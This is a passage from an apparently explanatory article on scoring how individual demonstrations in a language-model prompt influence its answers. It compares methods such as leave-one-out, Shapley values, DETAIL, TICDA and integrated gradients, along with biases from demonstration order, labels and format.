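TICDA's formula can be inaccurate for short prompts because it estimates the effect of a tiny change in a demonstration's weight, whereas deletion takes the weight from 1 to 0. For self-influence, the exact effect of deletion on the regression is larger by a factor of (1 − h/2)/(1 − h)². With thousands of rows, h is usually close to 0, so the factor is close to 1, but at h = 0.9 the factor is 55. Benihaddadene and colleagues warn that the estimate is inaccurate when there are fewer demonstrations than dimensions, as is usual in a few-shot prompt. They also derive a formula for the exact effect, which requires no extra fitting.

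Both methods also assume that deleting a demonstration leaves the other hidden states unchanged. Benihaddadene and colleagues tested this on TabICL, a tabular model, by deleting single rows and rerunning the model. The remaining hidden states changed by about 2.9% of their size with 512 rows, 0.5% with 4,096 and 0.2% with 8,192. So the assumption is reasonable for large tables, but the trend suggests it would be poor for twenty demonstrations. In a language model, deleting a demonstration can change only the hidden states that come after it, but these include the query's hidden states.

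To validate the scores, they were compared with actual leave-one-out effects on 38 datasets, using up to 4,096 rows per context. In addition, 20% of the labels were changed to wrong ones, and AUC was used to measure how well self-influence identified them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Method | Rank correlation with leave-one-out | Detection of wrong labels (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
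| TabDPT | TICDA | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| TabDPT | DemoShapley | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| TabDPT | DETAIL | −0.06 | 0.47 |
| TabICL | TICDA | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| TabICL | DemoShapley | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| TabICL | DETAIL | −0.11 | 0.37 |

TICDA took 2 to 3 seconds, at least a hundred times less than leave-one-out or DemoShapley. DETAIL was as fast, but its scores were no better than chance. The comparison may be unfair to DETAIL. Benihaddadene and colleagues set its λ to 10 and attribute their settings to the original paper, but that paper used 10⁻⁹ to look for wrong labels. DETAIL was also designed for prompts with few demonstrations, not for tables with thousands of rows.

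TICDA's good correlations are for self-influence. When Benihaddadene and colleagues used influence on queries instead, the correlation with leave-one-out on TabICL fell from 0.67 to 0.33. Explaining a particular answer would require influence on the query, so the method has much weaker support for that use.

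## How do order, labels and format distort the scores?

Deleting the mislabeled review C raises the probability of "Positive" from 0.70 to 0.80. This could be because C's label is wrong or because C is the only demonstration labeled "Negative". Without C, every remaining label is "Positive", and a model that tends to repeat labels from the prompt would become more likely to answer "Positive" to any review. A correctly labeled negative review in C's place might get the same score of −0.10.

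A score can reflect a demonstration's label, its position or the prompt's format rather than the demonstration's content. Methods that use hidden states have the same problem.

### Biases toward certain answers

Zhao and colleagues traced much of GPT-3's instability to three biases: majority-label bias, recency bias and common-token bias.

Majority-label bias is the tendency to answer with the label most frequent among the demonstrations. It can make a good demonstration look harmful. On DBPedia, a task with 14 topics, the average accuracy of a small GPT-3 model fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated that demonstration's label. Leave-one-out would give those demonstrations an average score of about −0.10, even if they were correct. The bias also appears in tasks without a fixed set of labels. On LAMA, a test of completing facts, 50.2% of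 the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although the correct answer was among those four only 24.7% of the time.

Demonstrations near the query affect the prediction more than earlier ones, and this recency bias can outweigh the majority label. Given three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. On LAMA, the model overpredicted the answers of the first two demonstrations by 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points, and those of the last two by 14.3 and 16.1.

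Common-token bias is a preference for words that are frequent in the text the model was trained on. GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on DBPedia, although both topics were equally common. This bias exists even without demonstrations, but it can still affect their scores. A demonstration labeled "artist" might raise accuracy by making a word the model underpredicts more likely, regardless of the demonstration's text.

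Majority-label and recency bias make a demonstration shift predictions toward its own label. Per-query scores include this shift, but much of it cancels out in a task-level score because it helps on queries with that label and hurts on the others.

### Calibration

To correct these biases, Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration:

1. Put a query with no content, such as "N/A", after the demonstrations.
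2. Record the probability the model gives to each label.
3. For a real query, divide each label's probability by its probability for "N/A".
4. Answer with the label that has the largest result.

With one negative and one positive review in the prompt, GPT-3 gave the input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. If a real query gets 70% for "Positive" from the same prompt, dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" and rescaling the results to sum to 100% lowers that to 59%.

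Calibration helped weak models most. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the small GPT-3 model with eight demonstrations had 54.0% accuracy before calibration and 82.0% after it. The largest model was already at 95.6% and ended at 95.3%. Accuracy still varied a lot between prompts after calibration. With four demonstrations, the small model's standard deviation across sets of demonstrations fell from 10.2 to 7.8 points on SST-2, but rose from 11.5 to 13.2 on TREC, a question-classification task.

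With two labels, a demonstration's calibrated leave-one-out score on the log-odds scale equals its score for the real query minus its score for "N/A". Suppose that deleting a positive review lowers the probability of "Positive" from 0.70 to 0.58 for the query, and from 0.62 to 0.52 for "N/A". The log-odds fall by 0.52 and 0.41, so the calibrated score is only 0.11. Nearly four-fifths of the review's effect was a general shift toward "Positive" that also occurs when the query has no content. Measuring this shift takes one extra run per prompt, which multiple queries can share.

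The subtraction assumes that "N/A" is neutral, but it may not be. Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of empty input affected accuracy, and they averaged over three such inputs. The shift toward "Positive" may also be useful. If most of the reviews a system receives are positive, the model is right to expect positive reviews, and calibration removes that expectation. For longer answers, Zhao and colleagues calibrated only the first token, so the method helps little with scoring a whole generated response.

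### Position

Nguyen and Wong measured how a demonstration's influence changes with its position. They took 100 examples from CB, a dataset about whether one text implies another, and arranged them in prompts of four demonstrations. They ran OPT 6.7B, an open model from 2022, on all 24 orders and calculated a separate influence for each example in each position. The absolute size of the influence was about 2% larger in the last position than in the first. The scores also spread out steadily toward the query, so good examples looked better there and bad ones looked worse. DemoShapley always scores a new demonstration in the last position, where its score is likely to be most extreme. This case study covered only one model and one dataset, so the 2% can't be assumed to hold for other prompts.

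*DETAIL* corrupted the label of one demonstration out of twenty and moved that demonstration through all twenty positions in prompts for Vicuna 7B. Accuracy was highest when the wrong label was near the front or the back, and lowest when it was in between. Recency alone doesn't explain this pattern, since it would make the wrong label most harmful right before the query.

One possible reason is that recency bias doesn't depend on whether the last label is right. A correct "Positive" in the last position also pushes the model toward "Positive" on every query, including the negative ones, so changing it to "Negative" replaces one bias with another. That could explain why the last position isn't the worst, but not why the middle is worse. A rule such as "divide every score by its position's average effect" would have been wrong for these prompts.

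*Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) moves the whole block of demonstrations to different parts of the prompt while keeping their order fixed. Scores measured with the demonstrations in a chat system's system message, for example, may not hold when the same demonstrations are in the user's message.

### Is order still a problem for newer models?

In an early example from Zhao and colleagues, swapping the order of two demonstration reviews lowered the accuracy of a small GPT-3 model from 88.5% to 51.3%. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) summarize two later findings in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*. In 2022, Yao Lu and colleagues found that reordering alone caused large swings, and that the best orders for one model often failed to transfer to another. In 2024, Amanda Bertsch and colleagues found that models were much less sensitive to order when their prompts contained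 hundreds of demonstrations.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, found that reordering demonstrations affected accuracy nearly as much as choosing different ones, but both effects were small compared with the swings in GPT-3. For each task, they drew ten sets of demonstrations and tested every set in ten orders on 500 questions. Across 15 models, accuracy had an average standard deviation of 1.97 percentage points between orders of the same set, and 2.25 points between sets in the same order.

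Most of the models were open, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The exception was GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2025 model, which was more sensitive to order (2.34 points) than to the choice of examples (1.98). Some of that may be sampling noise if its answers varied between identical runs. The larger open models were generally steadier than the smaller ones, though not in every family. Li and colleagues didn't test any full-size commercial model.

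Even a two-point change is large for attribution, because the in-context influence scores that Nguyen and Wong list run from about −0.022 to 0.031 in accuracy. An ordinary reshuffle can therefore change a prompt's accuracy by about as much as their strongest demonstrations do. A leave-one-out score of one or two points, measured in a single order, may not hold in another.

### Reordering by score

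If position matters, scores might show where to put each demonstration. *DETAIL* tested this by ordering demonstrations by self-influence, which is high for a demonstration that the others don't support. For Subj (telling subjective sentences from objective ones) and Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews), it put the two demonstrations with the highest self-influence first and the rest in ascending order. For SST-2, it sorted all of them in descending order.

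| | Subj | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, labels intact | +2.1 | +1.4 | +2.4 |
| Vicuna 7B, 3 of 20 labels wrong | +3.0 | +2.3 | +2.9 |
| GPT-3.5, labels intact | +0.2 | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| GPT-3.5, 3 of 20 labels wrong | +3.2 | +2.2 | +2.8 |

The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a random order. For GPT-3.5, the researchers arranged the prompt using scores calculated on Vicuna.

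The gains for Vicuna are real but modest, with standard errors of 0.6 to 1.1 points. Using different rules for different datasets also makes the method look better than it would on a new task, where the best rule is unknown. On GPT-3.5, reordering gave a clear benefit only when some labels were wrong, and it would be more natural to delete or correct the mislabeled demonstrations than to move them.

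In *PLR*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) search for a good order without scoring the demonstrations' influence. They give each demonstration a number that determines how likely it is to come early. They then sample orders from these probabilities, measure each order's accuracy, shift the numbers toward the best orders, and repeat. On Qwen2.5 7B with four demonstrations, one version of this method averaged 73.7% accuracy across five classification tasks, compared with 71.2% for a baseline they call Static. With 32 demonstrations, the averages were 76.9% and 74.3%. Much of the gain at 32 demonstrations came from the Subj task, which improved by 7.5 points, while a film-review task improved by only 0.5.

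These gains are about as large as those from DETAIL's scores, although the models and baselines differ. The search takes many more runs and needs labeled data to evaluate each order, but it needs no theory of what makes a demonstration suit a position. A high number means only that the demonstration belongs near the front, so it should not be read as an attribution. The numbers also can't represent a rule such as "put B second if A is first", because each demonstration's number stays the same whatever comes before it. Batorski and Swoboda combine several sets of numbers to represent such rules.

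A demonstration order that works well for one task is unlikely to help with another. Li and colleagues took the best of 128 orders on one set of mathematics problems, applied it to another set, and got about the same accuracy as with a random order.

### Do the labels have to be right?

A wrong label may not lower a demonstration's score. The effect depends on whether the model uses the pairing of inputs and labels, which researchers have disagreed about since 2022.

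*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* reported that it hardly matters whether the labels in demonstrations are correct. Sewon Min and colleagues tested six language models, each with two ways of making predictions, on 26 datasets with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Replacing every label with a random one lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Other changes had larger effects. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of their settings, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels directly. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show the model which labels are possible, what the inputs look like and what format to follow.

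The result may not be so general. A random label is often right by chance, about half the time in a two-label task. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification, though it still did better than with no demonstrations. A footnote in the paper also reports that several of the models were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even with correct labels, so they had little accuracy to lose on those datasets when the labels were randomized.

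Two later papers found that how much correct labels matter depends on the setup and the model. Kang Min Yoo and colleagues replied in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) that the effect of correct labels varied widely with the experimental configuration, including the template's wording and the model's size. Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped the labels in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023). Small models mostly ignored them and kept answering from what they had learned in training, whereas large models could follow them and give the wrong answers the prompt implied. Large models were also better at learning labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar".

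The reordering experiments in *DETAIL*, which used meaningless letters as labels, fit this picture. Making just 3 of the 20 labels wrong lowered Vicuna 7B's score by 5.8 to 10.7 points, depending on the dataset, and GPT-3.5's by 7.9 to 11.3. These drops are larger than the ones Min and colleagues found when they randomized every label, and the different label words explain why. A model can recover from wrong labels if it has already learned what the labels mean, but it has much less information to use if the demonstrations are its only source for that meaning.

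The two possibilities lead to very different scores. If the model ignores how reviews are paired with labels, Review C would get the same score whether its label, "Negative", was right or wrong, and no removal test could reveal the mistake. Each demonstration would contribute only a sample of the task's text, label words and format, which nearly every other demonstration also supplies.

If the model follows the pairing of inputs with labels, a demonstration with a wrong label can get a clearly negative score, as long as v is the probability of the right answer. If v is instead the probability of the model's own answer and most labels are flipped, the flipped demonstrations get positive scores.

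Flipping one label and rerunning the prompt is a quick way to find out which case applies. This check is worth doing for each model and task, because all the models in this dispute date from 2023 or earlier.

### Shortcut cues

Models can also learn to rely on an irrelevant cue from demonstrations whose labels are all correct. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added a cue, such as the word "movie" or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the demonstrations with one particular label. They then added the same cue to test examples with the other label. A model that had learned to associate the cue with the first label would get these examples wrong.

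With the sentence as the cue, the accuracy of OPT 13B on SST-2 fell by 33.7 points from 96.0%, and that of the smaller OPT 1.3B fell by 21.8 points from 90.1%. Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but on a set of product reviews the same cue lowered the smaller model's accuracy more. Cues at the end had the strongest effect, which is consistent with recency bias.

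In prompts with eight demonstrations, putting the cue in one demonstration did more damage than putting it in four. But on test examples without the cue, prompts containing it changed the OPT models' accuracy by less than 5 points in either direction.

A demonstration with a cue can therefore have a score near zero on an ordinary validation set and a very large effect on any query that contains the cue. Its label is right and its text is normal, so it doesn't look suspicious. When several demonstrations share the cue, leave-one-out may also miss their effect, just as it does with the near copies A and B. Tang and colleagues found that even a writing style, such as Shakespearean English, could work as a cue. Real examples could easily share a style by accident, for instance if most of the positive ones come from one website.

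### Format

The demonstrations in a prompt normally share a template, the fixed words and punctuation around each input and label. Changing the template can have a larger effect than changing the examples. According to Su and colleagues, Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied spacing, separators and capital letters in 2023 without changing the meaning, and found differences in accuracy of up to 76 points.

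Su and colleagues changed even less, varying only the character between demonstrations. They tried 30 characters. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects.

| Model | Best character | Worst character | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% | 33.7% | 39.8% | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0% | 41.5% | 49.7% | 5.7 |
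| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2% | 64.2% | 73.7% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 33.0% | 69.3% | 8.8 |

The gap between best and worst exaggerates the practical problem, because it depends on the two most extreme characters out of 30. GPT-4o did worst with a question mark, which few people would use as a separator. The standard deviations of 4 to 9 points are a fairer summary, and they are still two to four times the effect of reordering in *Order Matters*. A line break, the most ordinary choice, was one of the two separators that worked well across models. Naming the separator in the prompt also helped, and raised Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy on MMLU by 14.2 points.

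More capable models may be less sensitive to prompt format. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No format was always best, and GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5 but still affected by it. GPT-4o's results with separators show that greater capability doesn't reliably reduce sensitivity.

An experiment by Su and colleagues shows how a separator could change demonstration scores, although they measured accuracy instead. Llama 3.1 8B had to look up a key in a small dictionary in the prompt, and its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. A measure of how much the model relied on the relevant key was 25% higher with a line break than with a space.

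The choice of separator could change the leave-one-out score of the dictionary entry that holds the answer, even with the same query and model. If the separator gives 0% accuracy, the model fails with or without the entry, so the entry scores 0. With the best separator, accuracy is 95%, and removing the entry should eliminate nearly all of it, so the entry would score almost 0.95. The score would therefore measure the combined effect of the entry and the template.

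Nguyen and Wong suspected something similar for one of their low-scoring demonstrations, which came from PIQA, a test of physical common sense. It read "Goal: flashlight" followed by "Answer: shines a light". They suggest it would make more sense with the two parts swapped or with a better template. The demonstration's score was too close to zero to prove much, but the suggestion is a good one because an example that reads awkwardly in one template may read naturally in another.

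Two recent papers measure the effect of the template. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) treats features of the prompt, such as its wording and punctuation, as the players in a Shapley calculation, with accuracy as the payoff. The task was to say whether an element belongs to a set, and the order in which the prompt gave the set and the element made a consistent difference. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes a test with five templates that differ only in details such as "Answers" and "ANSWERS", or "A." and "A)". For each pair of templates, the test measures how much the interactions among the words of the question and its options change. A similar test for demonstrations could compute their scores under each template and check whether the rankings agree.

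### What a deletion changes

Taking a demonstration out of a prompt removes its content, and it also changes four other things:

- The prompt has one demonstration fewer.
- The balance of labels shifts.
- The other demonstrations change position. Those before the deleted one move closer to the query, and those after it move closer to the start.
- The prompt gets shorter.

These changes are largest where the biases are strongest. In the prompt with three positive reviews followed by a negative one, deleting the last review changes the label next to the query from "Negative" to "Positive" and leaves no negative example. The model's answers would probably change a great deal, regardless of the deleted review's content.

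Replacing a demonstration with another example that has the same label avoids nearly all of these distortions. The number of demonstrations, the labels and the positions stay the same, and so does the length if the examples are similar in size. In the earlier example, deleting a positive review lowers the probability of "Positive" from 0.70 to 0.58. For comparison, suppose we also try three other changes in the same slot. All the values are invented.

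| Change | Probability of "Positive" | Fall from 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the review | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Replace it with other positive reviews (average) | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Replace it with correctly labeled negative reviews (average) | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Keep its text but flip its label to "Negative" | 0.52 | 0.18 |

Deletion suggests that the review contributes 0.12. But an average positive review in the same slot would have contributed 0.09, so only 0.03 is specific to this review's content. The earlier calibrated score is similar, at 0.11 in log-odds compared with 0.14 for the fall from 0.70 to 0.67. The two corrections don't have to agree, because calibration removes effects that also appear for "N/A", while replacement removes effects that other positive reviews share.

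Even the 0.03 lead may be ordinary. Suppose we tried 20 replacements whose results had a standard deviation of 0.04. Their average would be precise to about 0.01, so this review is probably better than the average replacement. But its lead is less than one standard deviation, so we would expect four or five of the 20 replacements to do better.

The flipped label needs its own comparison. A flip keeps the text and position but replaces a positive label with a negative one, so it changes the label balance twice as much as deletion does. In the table, the flip produces a drop of 0.18, while correctly labeled negative reviews in the same slot produce a drop of 0.15. The full 0.18 therefore overstates how much the model relies on this review having the right label, because most of the drop comes from having a "Negative" in that slot. Only the remaining 0.03 could come from the mismatch between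 this text and its label.

The 0.12 is the right score for deciding whether the prompt needs a third positive review, since it includes the 0.09 that any positive review would supply. The 0.03 is the relevant score for deciding whether to keep this review or use another. In-context influence is closer to this second use because it compares a demonstration with its replacements, while leave-one-out and Shapley values include the effects of length and balance.

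### Other controls

Replacement holds position fixed, so its result applies to one slot. The simplest way to cover the others is to repeat the comparison with the demonstration in each slot and report a score for each, as Chang and Jia do with their position weights. In a prompt of four, a review that scores 0.08 next to the query and 0.01 everywhere else averages less than 0.03, and that average alone does not show that the review has much more effect next to the query.

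Whether to fix the order or average over random orders depends on the purpose, as it does for Shapley values, and so does whether to use one template or several. An explanation of a single answer should keep the order and template that produced it. When choosing examples for a library, it is better to test several templates and prefer the demonstrations that score well in most of them.

Each control multiplies the number of runs. Ten demonstrations with ten replacements each, in five orders and three templates, take 1,500 runs per query, plus 15 for the original prompts. Leave-one-out with one order and one template takes 11. One can reduce the number of runs by drawing an order, a template and a replacement at random for each comparison, and stopping when the averages are precise enough.

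The two prompts in each comparison should share the same order and template. If their separators differ, that alone typically shifts the score by several points for the models in the table above, far more than most demonstrations do.

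## How can one tell whether the scores are right?

Researchers can't observe a demonstration's true influence on a language model, so they test the scores indirectly. They delete demonstrations in order of score and see how the answers change, build prompts in which one demonstration should determine the answer, or use the scores to predict how well the model will do with new prompts. A method that passes one of these tests can still fail another.

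### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes the demonstrations one at a time, first in order from the highest score down and then, starting again with the full prompt, from the lowest score up. If the scores are right, v should fall faster in the first case. For the film reviews:

| Demonstrations removed | v, highest score first (A, B, C) | v, lowest score first (C, A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
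| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Leave-one-out gives A, B and C scores of 0, 0 and −0.10, while Shapley gives them 0.15, 0.15 and −0.10. Both methods rank A and B equally above C, so both pass the deletion test and the table doesn't distinguish them, although they disagree about whether A and B contributed anything. A deletion test checks the ranking of the scores, not their size. It also has to remove enough demonstrations to take out near copies such as A and B together.

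*DETAIL* used two versions of this test on its own scores, which come from a regression on the model's hidden states. Each prompt had 20 demonstrations and one query from AG News, the news-topic task. The researchers went through the demonstrations in order of score, either removing them or giving them wrong labels. They ran ten trials of 20 prompts each, on Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 13B. Accuracy fell fastest when they started with the highest scores, and fell slowly or even rose when they started with the lowest. Random choices gave results in between.

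This is good evidence that the ranking contains information about the answer, but some of that information may come from the labels alone. DETAIL's formula uses the query's true label, so it tends to favor demonstrations that share it, as it did in the film-review regression. The same tendency appears in the paper's handwritten-digit example, where removing the five highest-scored of nine digits took out most of the zeros and made the answer wrong, while removing the five lowest-scored left three zeros and a right answer. Simply removing demonstrations with the query's label first might do nearly as well. Comparing DETAIL with random removal can't rule this out. A better comparison would remove random demonstrations with the same labels as the high-scored ones.

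### Predicting new prompts, and the problem of circularity

Another test uses the scores to predict the results of prompts that weren't used to compute them. Predictions from Chang and Jia's datamodels correlated highly with the actual results. Unlike a deletion test, this test checks the relative size of the scores as well as their order.

However, a few strong demonstrations can largely determine the correlation. Suppose that two of ten demonstrations each raise v by 0.20, the other eight each raise it by 0.02, and each test prompt includes each demonstration with probability one half. If the scores for the two strong demonstrations are exactly right and the other eight scores are wrong only in sign, the correlation between predicted and actual results is still 0.92. The linear model of the film reviews also had a high correlation, even though it missed the overlap between A and B.

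Both tests also tend to favor methods that resemble them. If the test removes the top-scored demonstration and measures the fall in v, no method can do better than leave-one-out, because its scores are exactly these falls. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, a study from July 2026, makes this objection to two common measures: the drop in the response's log-probability after removing the top passages, and the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well the scores predict the relative effects of different deletions.

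The study's results mostly fit the objection. ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the results of random deletions, had the highest LDS for all three models on all three main datasets. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, and removing its top passage caused the largest drop for both Qwen models on those datasets. On Llama 3 8B, though, removing ContextCite's top passage caused a larger drop than removing AttriBoT's, so resembling the metric doesn't guarantee the best score when the method is only an approximation.

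Circularity in a deletion test matters less when the scores weren't computed by deleting demonstrations. DETAIL computes its scores without deleting any, so it could easily have failed such a test. Removing ten demonstrations together is a real test even of leave-one-out scores, because the effects of single deletions don't determine the effect of removing a group.

### Integrated gradients and LIME

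Two older methods for scoring single tokens can also score a demonstration if one adds up the scores of its tokens. LIME hides random tokens many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published in 2017, works with the embeddings of the tokens. It starts from a baseline input x′, often all zeros, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and averages the gradient of the output f along the way:

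IG(token i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · [average over t from 0 to 1 of the gradient of f for token i at x′ + t(x − x′)].

According to Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a page of notes on attribution methods, the reason for following a path is that the gradient at the real input can be zero even for an important token, because the output has already stopped responding to it. The notes also describe the completeness property, by which the scores of all tokens add up to f(x) − f(x′).

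The film reviews show what the path adds. Let a, b and c run from 0 (the review is absent) to 1 (it is fully present), and let

v = 0.50 + 0.30 × (a + b − ab) − 0.10 × c.

This formula reproduces all eight values in the original table. With all three reviews present, b = 1, so the gradient for A is 0.30 × (1 − b) = 0, the same as its leave-one-out score. Along the path, a and b rise together from 0 to 1, so the gradient falls from 0.30 to 0 and averages 0.15. Integrated gradients therefore gives A and B 0.15 each and C −0.10, which here equal the Shapley values.

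The scores are harder to check on a real prompt. The path brings in every token at once, including the instruction and the query, and the embeddings halfway along it don't correspond to any text. Some of the total also goes to the query's tokens.

*DETAIL* compared both methods with its own. It scored 20 demonstrations on 20 validation queries, removed the ten with the lowest total scores, and measured accuracy on 120 other queries.

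| Accuracy after removing ten demonstrations | DETAIL | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subj | 74.7% | 65.8% | 66.5% | 65.4% |
| SST-2 | 60.7% | 45.8% | 47.6% | 46.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 55.5% | 44.2% | 43.5% | 45.7% |
| AG News | 41.2% | 35.1% | 36.8% | 37.9% |

Integrated gradients and LIME did about as well as random removal, differing from it by at most 2.8 points, where the individual figures have standard errors of about 1.4 to 2.6 points. Integrated gradients took 458 to 1,208 seconds and LIME took 245 to 599, compared with 5 to 10 for DETAIL. Because the scores were tested on new queries, DETAIL's lead cannot come only from knowing the labels of the validation queries.

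*DETAIL* suggests that the two methods did badly because they were designed for tokens. That is plausible for LIME, since hiding one token of a label or an arrow breaks the format. It is less convincing for integrated gradients, because completeness means that a demonstration's token scores add up to its proper share of the total. The choice of which output to explain might matter more. If the scores were computed for the model's own answers instead of the correct ones, removing the lowest-scored demonstrations might not improve accuracy.

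### A prompt with one decisive demonstration

A deletion test has no correct ranking to compare the scores with. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, supplied one by building prompts in which a single demonstration settles the rule. Here is a short version of one of their tasks, called Add-or-Multiply:

```
a a → a a a a
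h h → h h h h
v v v → v v v v v
i →
```

The first two demonstrations fit two rules, "add two letters" and "double the number of letters". The third fits only the first rule, so the answer is "i i i". Without the third demonstration, "i i" would be just as good an answer.

The actual prompts had 10, 50 or 100 demonstrations, and the decisive one could be anywhere except first. Each task had 360 questions, and each of its two rules was correct for half of them. Four more tasks used other pairs of rules. In Verb-Object, for instance, the answer depended either on whether the verb was "like" or on whether the object was a city. A sixth task, associative recall, only required looking up a key that appeared earlier in the prompt.

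Ye and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on each task and discarded questions that a model still got wrong. The unmodified models showed similar patterns. They also counted how often the decisive demonstration ranked in the top two, because identifying the rule requires comparing that demonstration with another. With ten demonstrations, a random guess has a 10% chance of picking the decisive one and a 20% chance of including it in the top two.

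The methods were:

- Deletion, which blocks the model's attention to one demonstration in every layer. The others therefore keep their positions, unlike in ordinary leave-one-out.
- Gradient norm, which adds up the sizes of the gradient's entries for each token. It has no sign, so it can't separate helpful demonstrations from harmful ones.
- Input × gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding.
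- Integrated gradients, starting from zeros.
- Attention weights, similarity in spelling to the query and its answer, and asking the model to name the most helpful demonstration.

Deletion generally did best, as expected when the task cannot in principle be solved without the decisive demonstration. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their design favors deletion. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm usually did best, and integrated gradients did worst on all six tasks. No method was reliable across all the tasks and models, and some often failed even at associative recall.

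The benchmark also suits the gradient norm because the decisive demonstration has no near copy, so its gradient needn't vanish the way A's did in the film-review formula. A prompt with two decisive demonstrations would be a harder test for both the gradient norm and deletion.

### Why deletion missed half of the cases

Deletion was far from perfect on four of the five two-rule tasks. To find out why, Ye and colleagues removed the decisive demonstration and checked which rule the model followed. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

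| Task | Accuracy without the decisive demonstration, first rule right | Same, second rule right | Deletion ranked the decisive demonstration first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-Distinct | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
| Add-or-Multiply | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |
| Verb-Object | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.3% |
| Tense-Article | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| Pos-Title | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% |

In Verb-Object, the model defaulted to the rule that the verb mattered. When that rule was right, the model answered correctly even without the decisive demonstration, so deleting it made little difference. When the other rule was right, deleting it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Each rule was right for half of the questions, so deletion found the decisive demonstration in about half of them.

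Pos-Title doesn't fit this explanation as well, because the model had a much weaker preference there and deletion still succeeded only half of the time. The two tasks may differ in a way that can't be seen from accuracy. The model could have been unsure on every question in Add-or-Multiply, so that deletion lowered the probability even when the answer stayed right, but confident in one rule on some Pos-Title questions and in the other rule on the rest.

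Ye and colleagues treat these cases as failures of deletion, but the benchmark could also be at fault. It establishes which demonstration a careful reader would need, and the model may not have needed that one. If the model would have given the same answer with the same confidence without the decisive demonstration, that demonstration had no effect on it, and a score of zero is correct.

### Larger models and longer prompts

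In tests on Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, the gradient methods became less accurate as the models grew, while asking the model worked better on the larger ones. A method that works on a small model may therefore fail on a large one, and every model in the study was much smaller than today's leading systems.

By contrast, asking the model became less accurate on every task for both Gemma 2 2B and 9B as the number of demonstrations rose from 10 to 100, with correlations between accuracy and prompt length of −0.85 to −0.93. Some decline is expected, because the chance of guessing correctly falls from 10% to 1%. Even so, the gradient norm's accuracy on Gemma 2 2B rose on three tasks and fell only slightly on the others. The correlations use only three prompt lengths, so they show little beyond the direction of the change.

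The question to the model also included the correct answer, so it tested whether the model could find the demonstration that supports a given answer. That is easier than reporting which demonstrations the model had used.

### Do integrated gradients work after all?

*Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, presented at a 2025 workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference, reaches a more favorable conclusion. In it, Datta, Wang and colleagues report that integrated gradients reliably captures how individual examples influence a model's predictions. Later examples generally got higher scores, which agrees with the recency bias found with other kinds of methods.

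Several differences could explain the conflict with the other two papers, though the evidence doesn't settle which one does:

- **The question asked.** *DETAIL* added scores over 20 queries and tested them on new ones. A method could be right about each answer and still be poor at picking demonstrations for other queries.
- **The labels and tasks.** *DETAIL* used meaningless letters as labels, and Ye and colleagues used artificial rules. A path from zeros to a real prompt may behave differently when the labels are ordinary words. Ye and colleagues suspect that points along the path no longer represent the same task.
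- **The baseline.** On Gemma 2 2B, Ye and colleagues found that starting from zeros worked better than starting from padding tokens, which fill unused space in an input. Results therefore depend on this choice, but their poor scores came from the better of the two.
- **The prompt format.** Datta and colleagues report that some formats suit integrated gradients better than others.

Adding up the token scores is a less likely cause, because the overall pattern stayed the same when Ye and colleagues used each demonstration's highest token score instead of the sum.

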